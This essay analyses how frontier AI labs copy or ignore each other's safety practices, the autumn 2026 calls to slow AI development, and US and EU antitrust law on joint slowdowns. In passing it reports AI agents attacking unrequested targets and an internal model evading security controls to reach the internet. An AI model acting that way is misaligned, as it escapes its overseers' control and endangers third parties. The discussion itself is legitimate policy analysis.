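Google researchers proposed short "model cards" in a 2019 paper, and OpenAI expanded the idea into a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. That card described outside experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic published a card for its Claude models 17 weeks later. Google's cards are still less detailed than those of its two main rivals, according to the Future of Life Institute's panel.

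Labs now publish more documents, but the industry as a whole has not become more open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, including safety, training data and effects on users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

Part of that fall occurred because Stanford scored a different set of companies in 2025, adding DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them the average would have been about 50, so they account for roughly half the drop. Stanford also made several of its standards stricter, which lowered scores even for companies that had changed nothing.

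Some companies became less open, though. Of the nine companies in the index in both 2024 and 2025, seven lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, and the other four fewer than 10 each. The share of companies that agreed to prepare a report for Stanford fell from 74% to 30%. Anthropic prepared one in 2024 but not in 2025.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but the leading labs did not follow. OpenAI and Google earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and design. The most open companies tend to sell to other businesses, which suggests they disclose more because their customers ask for it. A lab with many individual users has less reason to match IBM, because few of those users would switch to a rival that published its model's size.

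Laws may be leading labs to disclose information privately instead of publicly. Partnership on AI reviewed 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* and found that developers increasingly share information privately, while public reporting remains uneven. SB 53, for example, requires labs to send the state quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. Governments may therefore know more about the labs than they did in 2024, even if the public knows less.

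In February 2026 Anthropic introduced the risk report. Unlike a system card, it comes out every three to six months, covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that only its staff use, and explains why the company went ahead despite the risks. METR has published an outside review of one section of the first report. In March, Williams and Freund found that no other frontier company did this in a structured way.

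The most similar step by a rival came 31 weeks after Anthropic's announcement. On September 28, OpenAI proposed that labs should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This would set a condition for training, whereas Anthropic's report mainly informs the public. The Hugging Face breach had also given OpenAI a reason to write such rules even without Anthropic's example.

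### Practices that did not spread

Few labs have copied xAI's numerical limits on answering restricted questions about weapons. Among the 12 frameworks METR compared, only xAI's and the start-up Magic's relied heavily on such numbers. Most labs describe their thresholds in words, which leaves them more room to decide that a model hasn't crossed one. xAI's record also gave other labs little reason to adopt its method. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave xAI a failing grade overall and found no procedure that tied its limits to release decisions.

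Trials with human volunteers, which compare how well novices do a dangerous task with and without a model's help, have also not become standard. Anthropic ran one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by mid-2026 none of the nine companies in the institute's index had run one for the flagship model under review. The trials are slow enough that a lab releasing a model every month or two would often finish one after the model had been replaced. Competition over release dates may have kept this useful safety practice from spreading.

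Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies on whistleblowers, employees who report wrongdoing. Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details in other ways. Recruits can see whether a lab has published such a policy and might care about it, so the slow spread of this practice counts against the idea that competition for staff strongly influences which safety practices labs adopt. Publishing a policy also costs little, so expense is unlikely to explain the delay.

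### How long rivals took

The table compares how long Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took to follow when another lab tightened or relaxed a safeguard. The lags for relaxed safeguards come from the cases described earlier.

| Practice | First mover | Lag in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightened** | | |
| System cards | OpenAI | Anthropic 17 |
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic | OpenAI 13, Google 34 |
| Biological safeguards | Anthropic | OpenAI 8, Google 10 |
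| Restricted hacking models | Anthropic | OpenAI 1 |
| **Relaxed** | | |
| Military use | OpenAI | Anthropic 24, Google 56 |
| Competitor clauses | Anthropic | OpenAI 26 |
| Late system cards | OpenAI | Google 7 |
| Images of public figures | xAI | OpenAI 32 |

The median lag before other labs follow is about 12 weeks for tightened safeguards and 26 for relaxed ones. In a simple race to the bottom, one would expect relaxed safeguards to spread faster.

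The comparison is fragile, however. It leaves out practices that nobody copied, and there may be no record when a lab quietly tests a model less thoroughly. Imitation also had the least to do with the shortest lags among the tightened safeguards, because OpenAI had been working on biological filters and verified access before Anthropic's announcements. Without the biological and hacking cases, the lags are 13, 17 and 34 weeks, well within the range for relaxed safeguards.

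## The public calls to slow AI development in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, the heads of several frontier labs publicly called for AI development to slow down. These calls are the most direct test so far of whether one lab can lead the others in restraint, because they concerned the pace of training itself and what the labs did next is on record.

### Before Amodei's essay

Anthropic had raised the idea in June, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company favoured a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms. That week, OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

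Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, did not think Anthropic's proposal was a genuine call to slow down. The condition gives his view some support, because Anthropic offered as a loose model arms-control agreements on nuclear missiles, which take years to negotiate. Anthropic could therefore promise to join a pause without expecting to have to.

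In July, 1,134 people working at labs including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about the pressure on their employers not to slow down unilaterally. BP faced a similar problem in Perth, where the first firm to raise prices lost sales until the others followed. The signatories couldn't commit their employers to anything, but because labs compete for scarce researchers, they have reason to listen.

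OpenAI acted first. On August 18, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources to safety.

OpenAI's leaders then began calling for wider restraint. On September 6 its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). On September 8 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. On September 11 *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had talked to staff about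 coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs.

Amodei published his essay the next day, so Anthropic wasn't the first lab that autumn to call for a slowdown. OpenAI had already paused some training.

### The step Anthropic took alone

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

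His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first.

| Step | Who has to act | Does it slow AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each lab. Anthropic committed itself at once | Not directly |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Frontier labs in democratic countries, with government support | Yes |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States and other democracies | Yes, if each side can check the other |

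Embedded evaluators would have access similar to that of employees. They would check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the lab trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

The first step is far easier for a lab than the others, since outsiders can watch a training run without slowing it. Anthropic therefore led on the easy step and made the harder ones depend on other people. Starting with evaluators still makes sense, because rivals can't see how fast a lab is training and so can't tell whether it has kept a promise to slow down. In Perth, every chain could look up BP's prices. Labs could get similar information about each other from evaluators, if the evaluators are allowed to report what they find.

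### The same-day replies

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the essay within hours, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Nvidia sells chips to most of the labs, so it would probably lose business if they trained more slowly.

Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards in his reply, which Kanchwala describes in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He added that pacing did not mean stopping, and warned against concentrating control of AI in a few hands.

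The executives' quick agreement with the essay is weaker evidence of leadership than rivals matching a price increase within hours would be, because they could agree without giving anything up or changing a training schedule. The quick replies probably also reflect views they already held, since Altman had raised a joint pause with his staff before the essay appeared.

OpenAI went further, saying it was working with Anthropic and Google. It thus reported direct contact between competitors, which matters more than any endorsement for the antitrust questions raised by a lawsuit that month.

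### A second pause and a White House accord

OpenAI paused again on September 20, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. The pause lasted until October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training has since run without live internet access, and that a central system can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

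On September 23, three days into this pause, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). The pause gave his promise some support, but OpenAI had stopped because of a security failure, and it resumed eight days after he spoke.

The US government had been hostile to slowing AI development. On September 8 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't. But on September 29 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

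Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

With a shared deadline, the six companies pay for auditors at about the same time, so none has to go first and lose business while it waits for the others. A government can arrange this more easily than a price leader can. But the accord spread only the cheaper part of Amodei's plan. Neither deadline limits how fast a company trains its models, and an auditor who visits occasionally will see less than an evaluator who works there.

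### Two announcements on November 30

In a second essay, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast collection of data. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic would use the time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay.

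Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It had paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. Parekh notes that Amodei called such steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

Six weeks is about half the time that a leading model now stays ahead. Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. Investors may have expected rivals to slow down too, or thought that a safer model would sell better. Part of the rise could also have been relief at hearing of no incident, since rumours had circulated that weekend that Anthropic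 had found a way to break encryption.

The other new step was a waiting period. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model more advanced than any before it, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security staff can use it immediately. Amodei suggested that the law he wants Congress to pass set the wait at 60 to 90 days.

Suppose a lab trains a qualifying model every 90 days. A 14-day rule would let it use its newest model to build the next one for 76 of those days. A 90-day rule would always limit its research to models at least one generation old, because a newer model would arrive just as each wait ended. The law would apply only to significantly more capable models, which should arrive less often than that, but Anthropic's 14-day version would still slow development much less.

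Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, which could loosen as safety methods improved, and that a lab prove its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Pachocki had suggested a shared measure of capability the week before, so the proposal can't all have been a response to Amodei's essay that morning, but they could have chosen the day because of it.

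That measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in eight would score 8, while a better model that always gave it one in four would score 4.

A shared number would make restraint easier to check, but perplexity has weaknesses as a limit. Labs would have to use the same test text and allow for differences in how their models split it into tokens. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's August pause covered, can also make a model much better at acting on its own without making it any better at predicting text.

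Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Valassis, by contrast, had given its rival both a price and a threat. OpenAI has proposed a unit of measurement but no number, so a rival that wanted to follow couldn't tell what it would have to do.

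### Which of Harrington's classes the statements fit

| Statement | Class |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, June: it supports a pause if other frontier labs stop on the same terms | How the firm will respond to rivals |
| Staff of several labs, July: companies are under pressure not to slow down alone | None, since no company was speaking, but closest to a recommendation |
| Pachocki, September 6: no lab can responsibly keep scaling at top speed for much longer | What rivals should do |
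| Amodei, September 12: Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | None, because the promise doesn't depend on rivals |
| Amodei, September 12: labs and governments should limit the rate of progress | What rivals should do |
| Altman, Musk and Hassabis, September 12: endorsements | What rivals should do, by way of praise |
| OpenAI: it is working with Anthropic and Google | None, because it reports contact |
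| White House Accord, September 29: companies make voluntary commitments | None, because a government organised it |
| Amodei, November 30: pretraining delay and 14-day wait | None, because neither depends on rivals |
| Altman and Brockman, November 30: every frontier lab should accept limits | What rivals should do |

Most of the autumn statements about other companies were recommendations, which Harrington expects to produce only small cuts at first. The labs' pauses of about two weeks and Anthropic's six-week delay fit that prediction, but OpenAI paused because of safety incidents and would probably have done so without any public appeals.

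Anthropic made the clearest conditional offer in June, when it was doing the least to slow down. Its later steps were smaller than the pause it had discussed, but it took them without waiting for anyone else. Valassis did the reverse, first raising its price unilaterally and then making a conditional offer. None of the statements in the table includes a prediction that rivals would slow down.

### Words and conduct, lab by lab

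| Lab | What it said | What it bound itself to | What it did by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The industry must slow down, and Congress should require it | Embedded evaluators; a safety team and outside auditor by December 31 | Began working with evaluators, launched Fable 5.2, then announced a pretraining delay, a pause in general releases and a 14-day wait |
| OpenAI | Labs should share standards and limits on capability | A safety team and outside auditor by December 31 | Paused some training in August and its most capable models' training in September, then launched GPT-6.2 Astra |
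| Google | Hassabis endorsed Amodei's first essay | A safety team and outside auditor by December 31 | No known pause |
| SpaceXAI | Musk endorsed Amodei's first essay | SpaceX: a safety team and outside auditor by December 31 | No known pause |

The accord is voluntary, so even the third column contains promises a company could break. Anthropic could also end its waiting period at any time.

No rival is known to have paused training during either of OpenAI's pauses, and Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 during the second. The closest match was Anthropic's pretraining delay, which Amodei announced 15 weeks after OpenAI's first pause and 10 weeks after the start of the second. Other safeguards have typically spread with a similar lag. If either lab led on slowing its training, it was OpenAI, even though Amodei wrote the best-known essay.

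The delay may have had more to do with Anthropic's position than with OpenAI's example. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said AI was speeding up its research enough to meet a threshold it had set for itself. Its scaling policy can require a delay at that point, but only if Anthropic clearly leads. A clear lead is doubtful, since GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's measure.

Google's silence is harder to explain as a lag. On November 29, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind publicly attributed Gemini's recent gains to self-improvement. Hassabis had endorsed an essay that gave this process as a reason to slow down. Google may have added safeguards that outsiders can't see, but its public conduct so far matches that of a follower that agrees with the leader but doesn't change its own practices.

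### Why a launch is weak evidence about training

Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on November 9 and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about two months after their leaders had called for a slower pace. Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's capability index, five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released 67 days earlier. At the usual pace, the record would have risen about 2.6 points in that time, roughly half as much.

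The launches are weak evidence of hypocrisy because they reveal little about whether the labs slowed their training that autumn. If a new generation takes three months to pretrain and another three for further training and tests, a model launched in November began in May, before most of the calls. If Anthropic starts its next generation in January instead of late November, customers would notice the delay only the following summer. In the meantime, the lab could keep releasing improved versions of models it had already pretrained.

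OpenAI's September pause shows that a lab's launches are a poor guide to its training activity. The company released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 while it had stopped training its most capable models, so an outsider judging by launches would have thought it was speeding up.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a lab has stopped training models because it has stopped releasing them. On September 8, five days after launching Astra, its best public model, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had found a proof for one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic's pause in general releases limits misuse by customers, but an unreleased model can still help the company's researchers build the next one. Only the 14-day wait addresses this internal use. The release pause also either began after November 9 or made an exception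 for Fable 5.2.

Above-trend progress is slightly better evidence, because it shows that any slowing did not offset the other forces raising capability. But a record advances in jumps, and one jump over two months is weak evidence of a trend. To judge the pace directly, outsiders would need to know when each lab starts its large training runs, how much computing power it uses and when its staff begin using the resulting model. Embedded evaluators could collect this information.

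### Alarm, advantage or both

The simplest explanation for the calls is that similar events had frightened the labs' leaders. OpenAI had lost control of its agents twice in a few months, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had suffered similar but less severe incidents. Staff were resigning and protesting. Days before Anthropic's stock market debut in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Such a common shock would lead several companies to make the same appeal even if they ignored each other. It also explains why OpenAI, where the worst incidents happened, was the first to stop training.

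A less flattering explanation is that a leader wanted to protect its position, since the lab in front stays in front if every lab slows by the same amount. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had been profitable for two consecutive quarters. Karpf accepted that Amodei might be sincere, but objected to letting the industry police itself.

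Some evidence supports this reading. In September Anthropic led commercially and OpenAI had the highest score on Epoch AI's index. These two labs made the most detailed proposals and are the only ones known to have delayed training. Google and SpaceXAI, which were further behind, offered praise. But the strongest labs also have the most dangerous models, so sincere alarm would produce the same pattern. Seeing a lab slow down while it was losing would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI came close to doing so in late September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a week after Anthropic had launched a strong competitor.

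OpenAI also had a practical reason to find its September pause acceptable. Siddiqui reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra's users were straining its computing capacity. A company short of chips gives up less by pausing a training run if it can use the freed chips to serve customers.

A related charge is regulatory capture, in which a company seeks rules that burden its competitors more than itself. The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued that the labs' calls are not an example of this, and Amodei's proposals partly support his view. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares the small developers that a large firm would normally want to burden. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. A company writing a law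 for its own convenience would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. The proposed law could still favour the leaders over their nearest challengers, because a lab close behind would reach the thresholds just as it was about to catch up.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts much of the proposed law but doubts the strategy behind it. He argues that Anthropic's example pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve safety, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. On this view, Amodei could make the problem worse even if he is sincere.

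David Sacks, who became the Trump administration's AI adviser in 2025, responded to the calls by saying that companies are free to slow down on their own. He is right that nothing stops them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done it briefly. His point also exposes calls that aren't backed by action, since a lab that thinks training is too dangerous to continue at full speed has a reason to slow its own training whatever its rivals do.

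But slowing alone achieves less. Suppose each of three labs has a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster at full speed and a 1% chance at a slower pace. If all three go at full speed, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If one slows down, it falls to 4.9%, and if all three do, to 3%. A lab that slows alone bears the full commercial cost of its slowdown but achieves only about a third of the possible reduction. It may achieve even less if its customers take their money to the other two and help them train faster. A sincere lab therefore has good reason to take a small step alone and ask for the rest to be made compulsory, which is roughly what Amodei did. A lab that wants credit for caution without losing much revenue has good reason to do the same, and a six-week delay is too short to show which motive a lab has.

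## When public leadership becomes an unlawful agreement

US antitrust law allows a lab to slow down in the hope that its rivals will follow, and allows the rivals to follow, but it prohibits the labs from agreeing to slow down together. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the labs' leaders made such an agreement in public.

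### Following a leader and agreeing with one

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Each of these takes at least two parties, so price leadership is lawful if the firms have no understanding with each other, even when it raises prices. In 2015 a federal appeals court applied this rule to four mobile carriers that had all raised their price to 20 cents per text message. An executive at one of them had called the increase "colusive" in an email, but the court ended the case because it found too little evidence of an agreement.

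Banning price leadership would be impractical. A judge would have to order each firm to set its prices as if it had no rivals, and no firm in an oligopoly can do that.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court decided how much a plaintiff must allege before such a case can go ahead. Telephone subscribers had sued the regional phone companies for staying out of each other's territories. They quoted the chief executive of Qwest, one of the companies, who had said that entering a neighbour's territory might be "a good way to turn a quick dollar" but wouldn't be right. The court rejected the complaint by seven votes to two because the companies could have made the same choice without an agreement. Each had its own reasons to stay in its territory and to expect its neighbours to do the same.

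Since *Twombly*, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand a company's internal documents, which usually contain the proof. Lawyers call these extra facts "plus factors". Common ones are direct contact between the rivals and conduct that would have hurt each firm if the others hadn't joined in. The second is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a purely tacit leader also does things that make sense only if others follow. BP, for example, lost sales in Perth every week that its rivals delayed.

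Rivals can form an agreement without meeting in secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors letters that named all eight as recipients and asked each to set a minimum ticket price for older films. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court held that it was enough that they took part "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited". In 1990 the federal appeals court that covers California revived a case against oil companies that had announced price changes publicly. It thought a jury could infer an agreement from the announcements combined with the parallel prices, if the announcements did little except help the companies coordinate. The subscribers filed their lawsuit in that court's territory.

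### Proposals that nobody accepts

A proposal that gets no answer isn't an agreement, so section 1 doesn't apply. In 1982 the president of American Airlines telephoned the head of Braniff, told him to raise fares by 20% and promised to follow the next morning. Braniff's chief recorded the call and refused. Prosecutors instead alleged attempted monopolisation, and an appeals court held that the call could qualify because the two airlines together carried about three-quarters of the passengers at Dallas–Fort Worth airport. This claim is available only when the proposer and its rival would jointly dominate the market.

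The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broader power, because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair methods of competition, and the commission counts an invitation to collude as an unfair method even if the rival ignores it. It used this power in its 2006 order against Valassis, the coupon publisher that had proposed a truce on an earnings call. Valassis settled without admitting that it had broken the law. The order barred similar proposals for 20 years, the commission's usual term, and expired in spring 2026.

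An earlier order involved conduct more like a training pause. In 1993 Stone Container, which made the heavy paper used in cardboard boxes, decided to halt production at some of its mills and buy rivals' surplus stock to raise prices. It told competitors about the plan in private conversations, press releases and published interviews. The FTC treated this as an invitation to cut output together, and Stone accepted an order in 1998.

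In June 2026, Anthropic made a similarly conditional statement, supporting a pause if other frontier labs stopped on the same terms. On November 30, OpenAI also asked rivals to restrain themselves, proposing that labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become. But Stone's plan had no obvious purpose except higher prices. The labs were also addressing governments, and US law protects companies that jointly ask for legislation, even if it would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railroads that had campaigned against truckers. A lab faces less legal risk when it asks Congress to impose a requirement on every lab than when it offers to act if its rivals do.

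Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so customers can't sue a lab over a proposal its rivals never accepted.

European Union law reaches further than section 1 because it bans "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Firms may not knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, and a single meeting can be enough to break this rule. In a 2009 judgment on Dutch mobile operators, the EU's Court of Justice presumed that a firm that stays in the market will act on what it has learned about a rival's plans. A firm that receives such information at a meeting generally has to distance itself publicly to escape liability.

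Even so, the EU court has been cautious about treating public announcements as collusion. In 1993 it overturned most of a European Commission decision against wood pulp producers that had announced their prices every quarter, because the structure of the market could explain why the prices moved together. The Commission later had more success with 14 container shipping lines that had announced intended price increases weeks ahead. They stated the amount of the increase but not the final price, which was more useful to rivals than to customers. In 2016 the lines promised to publish fuller prices and to announce them no more than 31 days in advance.

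### Carmakers and engineers

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and to install new devices only on dates that suited them all. In 1964, for example, the companies told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent suppliers that June, the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models.

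The carmakers settled that autumn through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a finding of guilt. The decree barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls. It also restricted joint statements to regulators about emission standards, because the companies had allegedly coordinated their position to persuade California that faster progress was impossible.

The EU's case concerned diesel cars made by Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group. All three companies could inject a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove more nitrogen oxide than the law required. A bigger AdBlue tank allows more cleaning between refills but takes up room in the car. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, which assured each that the others would not compete by cleaning beyond the legal minimum. In July 2021 the European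 Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the arrangement.

The commission objected to only some of the cooperation. It told the companies that they could lawfully standardise the AdBlue filler neck, set quality standards for the fluid and develop dosing software together. Those projects made the technology easier to use without limiting how well any company used it.

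In both car cases, companies agreed to do less for public health than they would have done in competition. Labs that agreed to test their models for longer would be doing the opposite, so these cases apply far more directly to a pact to weaken safeguards than to one to strengthen them. If three labs privately agreed not to test more than California law requires, the diesel decision would be a close precedent.

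*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a bigger problem for a safety pact. The society's ethics code forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, making bridges and buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court didn't need to decide whether this was true. It held that a defence can't rest on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

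Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which asks whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. According to *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, agreements between competitors to refuse to make certain products are usually illegal without further inquiry, although the Supreme Court has sometimes judged professional standards under the rule of reason. Even if AI researchers could claim to belong to a profession like engineering, they might still lose under that test, as the engineers' own society did.

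Suppose a pact to delay new models harms subscribers by 10 units because they wait longer for improvements, but benefits them by 4 because the models work more reliably. It also prevents 20 units of harm to people outside the market. Society gains 14 units overall, but a court that counts only effects on competition and customers sees a loss of 6. US antitrust law therefore gives least weight to the benefits that make AI safety different from ordinary product quality, such as a lower risk that a stranger will use a model to build a weapon.

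EU law leaves more room for agreements that raise a standard. In 2000 the European Commission approved an agreement by makers of more than 90% of Europe's washing machines to stop selling the least energy-efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefits were worth over seven times the extra cost of better machines, and that most buyers would also recover that cost through lower electricity bills. But in 2015 the Dutch competition authority rejected a plan by supermarkets to sell only chicken raised under better conditions, because it found that shoppers valued the improvement at €0.82 a kilo, while it would cost them €1.46.

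Companies that raise a standard may still face legal trouble. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW reached a deal with California to keep cutting emissions faster than the first Trump administration wanted to require. In 2019 the US Justice Department investigated whether the four had illegally agreed with one another, then closed the matter about five months later without taking action. The companies had dealt with a state government and could say that each had made its own choice. The investigation was still a warning that enforcers who dislike a policy may scrutinise the firms that support it.

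### The subscribers' lawsuit

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, plaintiffs who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they allege the four companies agreed to slow the rate at which they improve competing products. The plaintiffs are asking for triple damages, the standard award in private antitrust cases, and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

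The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also accept each company's right to slow down on its own, lobby for regulation and ask for an antitrust exemption, as Huamani (2026) noted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They object to "collective restraint" in place of "individual accountability".

The complaint relies on executives' statements and press reports, and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The labs had not responded publicly by the day after the filing, but each piece of evidence has a plausible innocent explanation.

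| Event in 2026 | The plaintiffs' reading | An innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| July: senior staff at several labs sign a statement about pressure not to slow down alone | Coordination was already taking shape | The signatories couldn't bind their employers, and they asked governments to act |
| September 12: Amodei's essay | An offer | Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators |
| September 12: Altman, Musk and Hassabis respond | Acceptance | They endorsed an idea without naming a date or a limit |
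| September 12 to 14: Amodei asks for a waiver, and Altman says OpenAI needn't wait for one | The labs knew the legal risk and went ahead | Amodei wanted permission first, and Altman was talking about safety assurance |
| September 15: OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says it has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | The rivals were in direct contact | They were cooperating on safety and had not agreed on a pace |

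Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence. Direct contact between rivals is a plus factor, and this contact began before the essay that supposedly contained the offer. If a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand records of what the labs discussed in those weeks. *Interstate Circuit* also helps them, since Amodei openly invited joint action and every rival could see who else was responding. If they can prove an agreement on pace, *Professional Engineers* would make it hard for the labs to defend it on safety grounds.

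Proving that agreement will be difficult. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* received specific terms and then complied with them. Amodei's essay proposed no limit on development speed that a rival could accept, and its plan for common limits depended on government support. Altman's remark about not waiting also looks like weaker evidence when read in full. He welcomed consistent federal safety requirements and said that OpenAI could start "providing this confidence" without an exemption or new legislation. A lab can do that by hiring auditors, without slowing its training.

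The plaintiffs also make a strained argument from the waiver request, presenting Amodei's question about whether the conduct was lawful as proof that the labs understood it to be coordination. A firm that has already made a secret deal rarely asks the government in public for permission to discuss one. If courts treated such requests as evidence of guilt, companies would have a reason to stop making them. The inference is stronger against OpenAI, which went ahead without the waiver, but only if the work it went ahead with included slowing down.

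The labs' conduct after the filing mostly helps them, because OpenAI's September pause followed a security failure and no rival is known to have matched it. Under the Sherman Act, an agreement can be illegal even if nobody carries it out, but subscribers can collect damages only for an injury. They would have to show that their chatbots would have been better without the agreement, which November's record scores make hard to argue.

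Even a successful claim might cost the labs little by their standards. Suppose the agreement reduced the value of a subscription by $1 a month for 20 million people over six months. The damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling, about 2% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter. A court order restricting safety talks could matter more, as could the prospect of lawyers reading every message the labs exchanged about them.

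No ruling in the case had become public by early December 2026. The next important step will probably be a motion to dismiss, in which the labs would argue under *Twombly* that public agreement with an essay isn't an agreement to restrain trade. On the facts known so far, the labs have the stronger argument. The plaintiffs could strengthen their complaint if evidence emerged that any lab had delayed a model because another had promised to do the same.

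### The argument over an exemption

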